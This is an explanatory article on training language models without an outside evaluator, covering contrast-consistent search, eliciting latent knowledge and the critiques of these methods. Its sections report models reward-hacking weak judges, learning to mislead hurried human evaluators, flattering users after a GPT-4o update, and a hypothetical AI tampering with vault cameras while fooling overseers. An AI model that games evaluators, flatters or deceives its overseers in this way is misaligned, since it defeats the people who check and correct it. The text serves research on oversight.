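# Training language models on their own internal consistency, without an external evaluator

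## Why researchers want to train without an outside evaluator

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. Developers turn it into an assistant using an evaluator, meaning any person, model or program whose judgments of the model's outputs supply the training signal. Since 2022, researchers have tried to do without one. The model itself labels a set of examples, for instance marking each of a few thousand claims true or false. An algorithm keeps the labels that agree with one another, and the researchers use those to steer or train the model. The general aim, called unsupervised elicitation, is to get a model to use what it already knows about a task without giving it any correct labels. The two best-known methods are contrast-consistent search, from 2022, and internal coherence maximization, from 2025.

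### The usual way of training a model

Developers first pretrain a language model by adjusting its parameters on a very large body of text until it predicts each next word well. The pretrained model continues whatever text it receives and has had no training on instructions or preferences. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, which shifts its parameters toward the behavior in those examples. For ChatGPT, the examples are ideal responses written by people or existing models, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

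In reinforcement learning, which comes last, the model writes responses to a prompt, each response gets a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. A program can supply the score when it can check the answer, as with arithmetic or code that comes with tests. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, gives the example of Seed1.5 Thinking, a model whose developers used such checkers for verifiable tasks and a learned scorer for open-ended ones.

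Most of what people ask an assistant to do can't be checked automatically, and people are too slow and expensive to score every output of a training run. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgments, often about which of two responses is better, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores the training outputs. A general-purpose language model with a grading prompt, known as an LLM judge, can do the same job.

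In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model is only as good as the human judgments it is trained on. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The oracle reward is what the developers want, such as a correct program. The human reward is the judgment of people working under time pressure, who overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The training reward is the reward model's imitation of the human reward, and it inherits those weaknesses. Reinforcement learning pushes up the training reward, and raises the other two only to the extent that they rise with it. Human ratings can also be noise. In the data behind *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), identical content received ratings across the entire scale.

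### When the evaluator cannot check the answer

When an evaluator cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, the model learns the evaluator's mistakes from its labels. Under reinforcement learning, the model also drifts toward whatever wrong answers the evaluator accepts, which researchers call reward hacking.

A school problem from an experiment in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) shows the second effect. A small model was asked how many pictures Randy, Peter and Quincy drew altogether if Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model worked out correctly that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. The judge, a larger model that saw the problem and the small model's solution but no reference answer, accepted 31.

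Wang trained models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on problems like this one, in twelve pairings of model and judge. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose in all eleven pairings where Wang recorded it. Accuracy on unseen problems never rose by more than 0.04 on average, and it fell under the weaker judges. In the worst case, the judge ended up accepting every answer while accuracy dropped from 0.33 to 0.02. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger model gained about five percentage points, but the smaller one had no detectable gain. The judge was at least as large as the trained model in all but one pairing, so an evaluator can fail even when it isn't the weaker model. Within each family of judges, however, the larger judge ended up accepting fewer of the wrong answers. These results come from tiny models on one task, in a single-author preprint for which an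 AI agent ran all the computations.

The best-known evidence about human evaluators is older and has not aged well. Wen, Zhong and colleagues had a model answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and had a model write programs. Paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. After reinforcement learning, their approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setting, while correctness barely changed. On the story questions, the share of wrong answers that evaluators judged correct rose from 41% to 65% with one of the two reward models.

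*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examines the code of that 2024 study. The reward model was never given the stories, and the model under training got versions so shortened that, by the paper's estimate, 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. Training under those conditions can teach a model only to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues reran one of the settings with a newer model and the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. With the stories shortened again, the newer model learned little but still did not hack the reward. The original team told them it had limited the information deliberately to imitate hurried human evaluators, though the 2024 paper does not mention this. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they do not dispute the general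 risk. The 2024 result still shows what can happen when the evaluator cannot check answers, but it probably greatly overstates the effect in ordinary training.

Training on human feedback can also make models more flattering or misleading. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI said this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had held flattery in check. Offline tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which, after training on human feedback, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other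 misleading language became more frequent on a marketplace benchmark.

The simplest replacement for an outside evaluator would be the model's verdict on its own answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this on school mathematics. One model wrote answers, judged them without a reference, and trained on its own verdicts. The share of answers it judged correct rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed at about 0.20. The experiment deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing written reasoning. With reasoning allowed, the gap shrank to about a tenth, because a model that is mostly right has few wrong answers to accept. Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one under review cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to about 1%. Comparing answers the model reached independently is therefore a much better signal than asking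 it whether an answer looks right.

Some researchers respond by keeping the evaluator and strengthening it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained to argue against each other in front of an AI judge exploit that judge less. In the experiments in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), accuracy collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising, and including true answers for just 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. Another option, called easy-to-hard generalization, is to train on easy examples with reliable labels and hope that the skill carries over to hard ones. All of these approaches still need some outside source of correctness, while unsupervised elicitation is based on the bet that the model already contains a source of correctness.

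### Knowledge that the model already holds

The argument for that bet is that predicting human text well requires knowing a good deal about what the text describes. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that pretrained models have already learned concepts such as mathematical correctness, truthfulness and helpfulness. If so, further training mainly has to direct the model to the right concept. Researchers use the term "latent knowledge" for information that a model holds internally, whether or not its outputs express it.

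One test of internal coherence maximization shows how far a model's latent knowledge can exceed its evaluators'. The task was to pick which of two blog posts was by a man, when the other was by a woman. The researchers chose it to study what pretrained models already know, not to build a better gender predictor. Human annotators were right 60% of the time. A pretrained model reached about 80% after training on golden labels, the labels that a benchmark takes as correct. Internal coherence maximization, which uses no correct labels, did about as well. Papers in this area treat the score from golden labels as a ceiling, the score that a method would reach with perfect supervision.

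Researchers can access such knowledge in several ways. The simplest is to write a prompt. In zero-shot prompting, the model gets only the question. In few-shot prompting, the prompt first shows some labeled examples so that the model can infer what the labels stand for. A second way is to fine-tune the model on a set of labels, which changes the model itself. A third is to read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a text. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. A linear probe, a common kind, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and a high total counts as "true".

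Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.1. The probe orders five of the six true-false pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

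### Kinds of consistency

Without correct labels, something else has to separate good labels from bad ones, and the candidates are all forms of agreement.

The simplest consistency rule is that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Researchers write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and call the two versions a contrast pair. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction in the model's activations along which the two versions get confident, opposite values.

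Two further constraints apply to sets of labels. Mutually exclusive answers cannot both be right, so if two solutions to a sum give 31 and 41, at least one is wrong. Preferences have an order, so "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true. The second constraint suits reward models, whose training data consist of such comparisons. These constraints are called logical consistency, and anyone can write them down without knowing the answers.

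Mutual predictability measures how well a model can infer each label in a set from all the others. For each item, the model reads the rest of the set with its labels and assigns a probability to the label in question. The score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, so four labels that each get a probability of 0.9 score about −0.4, and four that each get 0.5 score about −2.8. A set scores well when the model recognizes a single concept that explains all its labels. Giving every item the same label also produces a high score, so Wen, Ankner and colleagues add logical constraints to prevent this.

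The last kind is agreement between repeated samples. The same model answers a question many times with some randomness, and the most frequent answer becomes the label or earns the reward. The pictures problem shows the weakness of this method. If six out of ten attempts end in 31, training toward the majority makes 31 even more frequent. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* says this happens because consensus contains no independent evidence of correctness.

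### A consistent set of labels can be entirely wrong

Wen, Ankner and colleagues illustrate their scoring with four statements about harmlessness, which also show that logical consistency alone allows more than one labeling. ("Hacking unit tests" means making a program pass its tests without making it work.) The four statements can be marked true or false in sixteen ways. The rule about the order of preference requires the first two labels to differ and the last two to differ, which leaves the four labelings below.

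| Statement | Correct | Exact reverse | Mixed | Mixed, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying is more harmless than honesty | False | True | False | True |
| Honesty is more harmless than lying | True | False | True | False |
| Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code | False | True | True | False |
| Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests | True | False | False | True |

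The correct labeling satisfies every constraint, but so does its exact reverse, in which all four labels are wrong. Each constraint only requires two labels to differ, and swapping both keeps them different, so adding more pairs of this kind would not help. The rule for mutually exclusive answers does exclude the reversed labels of one right and two wrong answers, because they would mark two different answers true. But it still allows every answer to be marked false. A set of labels that breaks a constraint therefore contains at least one error, but a set that breaks none may still be entirely wrong.

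Mutual predictability gives the two mixed columns low scores, because a model given the label that honesty is more harmless than lying will assign a high probability to the label that correct code is more harmless than hacked tests. The first two columns each follow one rule throughout, harmlessness in the first and its opposite in the second. Wen, Ankner and colleagues expect the first to score higher because of the meaning of "harmless" that the model has learned. The logical constraints allow both columns, so a model that had learned the opposite meaning would give the reversed column the higher score.

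The same ambiguity arises whenever researchers fit a probe without labels. The probe may separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly without showing which group is the true one. Reversing the sign of its scores turns an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) choose whichever direction gives the higher AUROC, as earlier work on contrast-consistent search had done, but this requires the benchmark's golden labels. On a task that nobody can label, researchers would have to choose the direction another way, for example with a few easy statements whose truth is not in doubt.

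## 2021–2022: contrast-consistent search

### The question behind the method

In December 2021, a year before contrast-consistent search appeared, Christiano, Cotra and Xu asked in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how to make a model report what it knows instead of what a human would believe. They worked with the Alignment Research Center, which looks for training methods that hold up even in the worst case.

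Their example is an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. The building has too many sensors and moving parts for a person to operate, so an AI system runs it. The system relies on a predictor, a model that takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for the sequence whose predicted footage people would rate highest. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera while the footage still looks perfect.

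To predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to take the tampering into account, so its internal computation contains information about the theft that the people watching lack. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a second output that uses this computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can train the reporter only on cases they understand, and that training could produce either of two very different reporters. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal information into human terms, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. The two give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, but when the camera still shows a diamond that has been stolen, only the direct translator reports the theft. If people mislabel even a few training cases, training favors the human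 simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues test a training method by looking for any conceivable case in which it would produce the human simulator. One idea is to prefer simple reporters, since translating a few concepts should take less machinery than imitating all of a person's reasoning. But the translator may have to become more complex as the predictor grows. The simulator's complexity depends only on the human, so it could be simpler than the translator when the predictor is large enough.

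Another idea is to penalize the reporter when its answers across many inputs are inconsistent, such as when it reports tampering in one scene and none in a nearly identical scene where the signs are hidden. Christiano and colleagues reply that a reporter could learn to give answers that merely look consistent to a human checker. They suspect that some such strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency checks would be enough to determine the truth, but they call this argument far from watertight.

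Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center held a contest for proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, the center received 197 entries and awarded $274,000, but most entries explored approaches it had already considered.

### How contrast-consistent search works

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) treated the question empirically in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They looked for a method that would work on existing models, though not necessarily on every conceivable one. Their method takes a language model and a set of yes-no questions without answers, and produces a linear probe that answers such questions from the model's activations. The method doesn't change the model.

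The researchers first build the contrast pairs. The two answers can be "Yes" and "No" or any other mutually exclusive pair. For a film review, the prompt can ask whether the sentiment is positive or negative, with one version ending in "positive" and the other in "negative". The researchers then run both versions through the model and record the activations at the last word, usually in the last layer.

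The two versions of a question end in different words, and one is true while the other is false. Only the difference in truth is useful. A probe that detected only the last word could assign a probability of 1 to every "Yes" version and 0 to every "No" version. The probabilities in each pair would be fully confident and sum to 1, but the probe would answer "Yes" to every question.

To prevent this, Burns and colleagues average the activations of all the "Yes" versions and subtract that average from each of them. They do the same for the "No" versions. Suppose one activation number averages 5 across the "Yes" versions and 1 across the "No" versions, and for a particular question it is 5.5 in the "Yes" version and 0.5 in the "No" version. After the subtraction, the values are 0.5 and −0.5. This removes the gap that the last word creates for every question and leaves the difference between this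 pair and the average pair.

The subtraction depends on "Yes" and "No" each being correct reasonably often. If "Yes" were always correct, every statement ending in "Yes" would be true and every one ending in "No" would be false, so subtracting the averages would remove the difference in truth along with the difference in wording. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets using the known labels. Without labels, researchers would need another way to balance the questions, such as randomly choosing which candidate answer to call "choice 1".

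The probe adds a constant to its weighted sum of the activations and converts the total, s, into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A total of 0 gives 0.5, 2.2 gives about 0.9, and −1.4 gives about 0.2. Let p(yes) be the probability the probe assigns to the "Yes" version being true, and p(no) the same for the "No" version.

Training adjusts the weights and the constant to make two penalties, called losses, as small as possible:

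- consistency loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²
- confidence loss = [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The confidence loss is small when at least one of the probabilities is close to zero. The total loss is the sum of the two losses, averaged over all pairs.

Suppose the probe gives p(yes) = 0.9 and p(no) = 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.05. To answer the question, the method averages p(yes) and 1 − p(no), because the two are rarely equal. Here the average is 0.85, so the answer is "Yes". The table shows this case and four others.

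| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Averaged probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

The second and third rows show why the method needs both losses. A probe that always gives 0.5 has zero consistency loss, and a probe that always gives 0 has zero confidence loss, but neither distinguishes true statements from false ones.

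Burns and colleagues train the probe ten times from random initial weights and keep the version with the lowest total loss, a choice that also uses no labels. Training is fast because the probe is so small.

### Which direction means "true"

The last two rows of the table show probes that give the opposite answer. Swapping 0.9 and 0.2 leaves both losses unchanged, because the formulas treat the two versions of the question alike. Replacing each probability with its complement, which gives 0.1 and 0.8, happens to lower the total to 0.02. A perfect probe and its exact reverse would both have a loss of zero, so the losses don't determine which of the two groups of statements is true. This ambiguity affects any probe fitted without labels.

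Burns and colleagues calculated accuracy both ways on each test set and reported the higher figure. No probe can score below 50% under this rule, and random guessing would average about 52% on a test set of 400 questions. For a probe that is right about 70% of the time, a few dozen questions with known answers would usually be enough to make the same choice.

The paper also describes a way to tell which group is true without labels, using conjunctions. Suppose the probe places "Cats are mammals" in one group and "22 + 59 = 237" in the other. Exactly one of them is true, so "Cats are mammals and 22 + 59 = 237" must be false, and the group it falls into is the false group. Joining the same statements with "or" gives a true statement, which should fall into the other group.

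This works only if the model evaluates combined statements correctly and the probe can read the result. Swapping true and false everywhere would make "and" behave exactly as "or" does, so identifying which label means true depends on the model treating the two words differently. Burns and colleagues say the idea is possible in principle but report no experiment with it.

### What the experiments found

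Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. The models were RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5, UnifiedQA and T0, all small and old by current standards. The datasets covered the sentiment of reviews, the topics of news articles, logical inference, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. The researchers used 1,000 examples from each dataset, except one that had only 500. They trained the probe on 60% of the examples and tested it on the rest, using about nine differently worded prompts per dataset.

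They compared the probe with zero-shot prompting, which takes the answer from the model's output probabilities. Because models often favor one answer regardless of the question, they also calibrated this baseline by shifting the threshold until half of the answers fell on each side. Calibration raised the average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. They also trained a linear probe on the correct labels as a ceiling. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over datasets and prompts.

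| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | Contrast-consistent search | Probe trained on golden labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |
| Average without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The averages leave out T0 because its developers had already trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five models, contrast-consistent search beat calibrated zero-shot prompting by four percentage points, about a quarter of the distance to the ceiling. Without T5, the average advantage is just under two points. The probe's accuracy also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with an average standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the calibrated baseline.

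The remaining 12.5-point gap reflects more than missing knowledge, because golden labels also teach the supervised probe what each task requires. The four-point gain over prompting is modest, but Burns and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a method that sees neither labels nor the model's answers could find anything related to truth, and in most of these models it did. ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference, lists the work as a poster.

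#### When the model's outputs are misleading

A method for finding latent knowledge should keep working when the model's outputs are wrong. To test this, the researchers began each prompt with questions and absurd answers, such as that life expectancy in the United States is ten years and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They hoped a model would imitate the false answers even if its activations still reflected the true ones.

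With UnifiedQA, calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The other models were much less affected. Averaged over the five models, zero-shot accuracy fell by 1.8 points, and GPT-J did better with the false answers in the prompt.

The UnifiedQA result is also weaker evidence than it looks. In a footnote, Burns and colleagues report that a series of correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may come from an unfamiliar prompt format rather than from the model imitating falsehoods. The result also depends on which activations the probe reads. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the output. A probe on the encoder kept its accuracy, but a probe on the decoder fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as large a drop as the baseline's.

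Another experiment separated activations from outputs more cleanly. Burns and colleagues took a version of DeBERTa with no extra fine-tuning and put the word "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the prompt, before the review, which made the model's output at the last word a poor guide to the sentiment. On Amazon reviews, a classifier based on that output was right 71.6% of the time, compared with 93.7% for contrast-consistent search, so the activations held information that this output did not reflect. However, the researchers made the output uninformative themselves, which is different from a model giving false answers for its own ends. They did not test the method on lying models because they knew of no existing setup for doing so.

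#### Whether the probe finds truth

A probe could score well on film reviews by detecting sentiment rather than truth, so Burns and colleagues trained the probe on each dataset and tested it on all the others. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across datasets, 0.6 points more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. This is good evidence that the activations share some structure across tasks, but weaker evidence for a single "true" direction. The researchers centered the activations separately for each dataset and counted the better of the two orientations on each test set, so a direction that meant "true" on one task and "false" on another could still score well.

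The method also needed little data and sometimes worked after training on a single contrast pair, though results on such small samples varied widely. An even simpler method did nearly as well. For each pair, the researchers took the difference between the two centered activations, then found the direction along which these differences varied most (the top principal component). Splitting the pairs at zero along that direction gave an average accuracy of 70.1%. A variant based on finding two well-separated clusters gave 70.2%.

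The consistency and confidence losses therefore added only about one point over looking for the most prominent difference between the two versions. Burns and colleagues concluded that truth often stands out strongly in a model's representation. The result also suggests a risk that another feature might stand out more. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) later proved that features unrelated to knowledge can also satisfy the method's consistency conditions.

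Burns and colleagues name two requirements that the method cannot check. The model must be able to judge whether a statement is true, and it must do so while processing the text. Otherwise, the activations contain no answer for a probe to find. They also describe extensions they did not build, such as further consistency constraints and a way to handle questions without clear-cut answers.

### Burns's argument for superhuman models

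Collin Burns, the paper's lead author, was more interested in future models than in the six he tested. He imagined a much stronger language model that could predict news articles from their publication dates, including future dates. Such a model would contain knowledge that no person has, so people could not reliably rate its claims about next year. This is the same problem as in the vault example, with news in place of footage.

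Burns argues that human feedback works on ordinary questions because people can answer them, so its success there is little evidence about questions they can't answer. An unsupervised method never uses human judgments, so he thinks its success on questions people can check is meaningful evidence that it will work on questions they can't.

He also gives reasons to expect that a probe could find truth. Language models learn features that help them predict text, and truth should be one of these features, because a text that has been accurate so far will probably stay accurate. Learned features often correspond to simple directions in the activations, as sentiment does. Truth also obeys the rules of logic, which few other features do.

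Burns sees two serious obstacles. One is that a superhuman model might have accurate beliefs about the world without ever working out whether a particular English sentence is true. He replies that if a prompt contains many very hard questions with correct answers, a sufficiently good predictor should continue with correct answers if it knows them, and to do that it has to represent that the text is truthful. If this doesn't happen by default, he expects that developers could make it happen by changing the prompt or the training. He puts the chance that future models will represent truth in a suitable way at roughly 75 to 80%, and much of that estimate depends on such changes.

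The other obstacle is the human simulator in a new form. A model trained on human text will probably represent what a human would say, and that feature also obeys the rules of logic. A consistency loss could lead to it just as easily as to the model's own beliefs. Burns's plan is to find every feature of this kind and then choose among them:

1. He expects a model to represent only a few truth-like features consistently. What a human would say is often useful for prediction, while what Bill Gates in particular would say rarely is.
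2. Researchers could find the features one by one, requiring each new direction to be consistent but uncorrelated with the ones already found.
3. They would then need only a little more information to pick out the model's beliefs. Burns's usual guess is one to three bits, enough to choose among two to eight candidates.
4. Questions that no human can answer could supply that information. On those questions, the feature for what a human would say should stay near 50%, and the feature for the model's beliefs should be close to 0 or 100%.

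The last step fits well with the confidence loss. A probe that gives 0.5 to both versions of a question incurs a penalty of 0.25, so training on questions that baffle people would itself favor the more confident feature. This breaks down in the vault example, where people who watch the doctored footage are confident and wrong about the diamond, and so is a feature that tracks their opinion. Researchers would have to identify the right feature on questions where people admit ignorance, and then trust that it still tracks the model's beliefs on questions where people are fooled.

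Burns also considers a model that represents what a misaligned AI system, one with goals its developers did not intend, would say. This feature could be confident on exactly the questions where humans are not, so the 50% test would not expose it. He suggests a simulated liar must keep track of when it is lying. Its lies should then be easier to predict from the activations behind its own answers than from those behind the honest ones, and researchers could measure the difference. He describes this as a rough sketch, and it assumes researchers have already isolated both features.

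The 2022 experiments test very little of this argument, as Burns acknowledges. He guesses that the models of the time represented roughly what a human would say is true and nothing beyond it. All ten datasets consisted of questions that people can answer, so a probe that tracked human opinion would have scored about the same as one that tracked the model's own beliefs. The results show that a probe trained without labels can find a truth-like feature, but not whether that feature tracks human opinion or the model's beliefs.

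Burns disagrees with Christiano and colleagues mainly about how simply a model represents the truth. A linear probe works only if truth lies along a direction in the activations, and Burns expects something like that to remain true of much stronger models. Christiano and colleagues worry about a model whose internal concepts are so unlike human ones that translating them is harder than imitating a person. Their objection only requires that such a model be possible, so it could hold even if these models are rare, as Burns's plan requires.

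Burns later joined Wen, Ankner and colleagues in developing internal coherence maximization, which replaces the probe with labels that the model assigns itself.

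## 2023–2024: proofs and experiments against contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search can find truth only if few other prominent features satisfy its two losses, and Burns expected this condition to hold. In December 2023, Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind challenged that expectation in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the losses, and they built prompts on which the method found something other than truth. Other researchers had published more limited criticisms earlier that year.

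### Any yes-or-no property satisfies the losses

Take any yes-or-no property of a question q, and let h(q) be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The property could be that the correct answer is "Yes", that the question contains the letter z, or that a coin tossed for that question came up heads. Now define a probe that gives p(yes) = h(q) and p(no) = 1 − h(q). Theorem 1 says that this probe has the lowest possible loss and that its answers reproduce h. The proof consists of putting these values into the formulas:

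- consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0
- confidence loss = [the smaller of h and 1 − h]² = 0, because h is either 0 or 1
- averaged probability of "Yes" = [h + (1 − (1 − h))]/2 = h

Both losses are squares, so neither can go below zero. A perfect truth probe reaches zero on both, but so does a probe that is certain of "Yes" whenever a question contains the letter z and certain of "No" otherwise. Burns and colleagues already knew that a reversed truth probe scores equally well, but it is only one of many such probes.

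Theorem 2 extends the result to probes whose probabilities lie between 0 and 1. For any probe and any list of yes-or-no answers, another probe exists that has the same loss and gives those answers. The new probe keeps the original probabilities wherever they already give the desired answer, and replaces both with their complements everywhere else. For example, a pair of 0.9 and 0.2, which means "Yes", becomes 0.1 and 0.8, which means "No".

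The original loss goes down when this happens, because its confidence part only rewards probabilities close to 0. Farquhar and colleagues remove this bias by taking the smallest of p(yes), p(no) and their complements. The smallest value is then 0.1 before and after the replacement, so the total stays at 0.02. They use this corrected loss in the second theorem and in all their experiments.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. A linear probe can use only what the activations express along some direction, so it may be unable to represent a property as arbitrary as a series of coin tosses. Farquhar and colleagues say that which probe training finds depends on the prompt, the training procedure and the language model, and that no argument guarantees that these will favor truth. Experiments are needed to determine which feature a probe learns.

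### Banana and Shed

In each experiment, the team compared an ordinary prompt with a changed one. They used T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Besides contrast-consistent search, they tested two simpler methods that ignore consistency: the top-principal-component method from the 2022 paper, and k-means, which sorts the differences within contrast pairs into two clusters. A probe trained on correct labels served as the ceiling. They trained each method from 50 random starting points and reported every result, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss out of ten.

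One dataset consisted of film reviews, with prompts ending in "positive" or "negative". The researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. With the original prompts, all three unsupervised methods identified the reviews' sentiment well on Chinchilla. With the added words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, the same as guessing. The two simpler methods sorted the prompts by the added word instead. So did many of the contrast-consistent probes, some with 100% accuracy, but others that started from different random weights did not. The probe trained on correct labels still identified the sentiment, so the activations contained that information.

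This result is puzzling because both versions of a question end in the same added word. A probe that only detected "Banana" would give both versions the same probability, and the consistency loss would penalize it. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, by Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), explains that a model can also represent combinations of features. Suppose one activation number depends on both the answer and the added word, as follows.

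| Added word | Version ending in "positive" | Version ending in "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | +1 | −1 |
| Shed | −1 | +1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 |

Contrast-consistent search subtracts the average of each column to hide which answer a prompt ends in. Here both averages are zero, so the subtraction changes nothing. A probe that reads this number satisfies both losses because it gives opposite, confident probabilities to the two versions of every question. It answers "positive" for every Banana prompt and "negative" for every Shed prompt. Laurito and colleagues assume that models represent such combinations along separate directions, and cite earlier evidence for this.

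Truth has the same structure in these prompts. "Positive" is correct after a favorable review and "negative" after an unfavorable one, so whether a prompt is true depends on both the review and the answer. The subtraction preserves information about whether the prompt is true for the same reason it preserves information about the added word.

The effect varied by model and task. The instruction-trained T5 was less affected by the added words, though some of its contrast-consistent probes still learned to detect them. When the task was to choose a text's topic, Chinchilla's activations separated right and wrong choices more strongly than they separated Banana and Shed, and the two simpler methods still did well. With the plain T5, the unsupervised methods gave near-random results on that task even though a supervised probe could solve it, so the activations contained the answers, but not prominently.

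### Salience

A salient feature is a property of the data that stands out strongly in the model's representation. Laurito and colleagues make this precise by measuring how much the activations vary along a direction. Let X be the reading along some direction for one version of a question, and Y the reading for the other, both after subtracting the averages. The variance of the difference between them is:

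variance of (X − Y) = average of X² + average of Y² − 2 × average of XY

The first two terms are large when the readings are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. A pair with readings of 0.5 and −0.5 contributes 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1, while a pair with 0.5 and 0.5 contributes nothing. A direction with high variance therefore tends to have a low loss, and principal component analysis picks out the direction with the highest variance.

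Farquhar and colleagues measured how often contrast-consistent search and principal component analysis gave the same answer. Two independent classifiers that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The two methods agreed more often than independence predicts in every case tested. Agreement alone is weak evidence, since two good truth detectors that struggled with the same hard questions would also agree. But principal component analysis ignores consistency, and on Chinchilla it matched or beat contrast-consistent search, with less variation between runs. Burns and colleagues had found an accuracy gap of only about one point between the two methods, so the consistency loss probably contributes little.

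The wording of an instruction can change which feature is most salient. Farquhar and colleagues asked models whether proposed answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, were true. One prompt only asked the question. Another added an instruction to read questions literally and avoid myths, and a third attributed that instruction and the responses to a "Professor Smith". On Chinchilla, the plain prompt gave the worst accuracy, especially for the simpler methods. The other two models showed less systematic differences. The researchers argue that such wording should not matter if the probes detect truth, and that nobody has a principled way to choose the right prompt.

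In a similar experiment, Laurito and colleagues tested three prompt wordings on Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, using a dataset of factual claims. A supervised probe reached 81% with all three, so the information about truth was about equally available each time. Contrast-consistent search reached 66% with the plain prompt, 73% with the literal instruction and 76% with the professor prompt. The wording seems to have changed how strongly truth stood out in the activations more than how much information about it they contained. This counts against the explanation that the instruction adds such information by making the model assess the answer more carefully.

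### Alice's opinion

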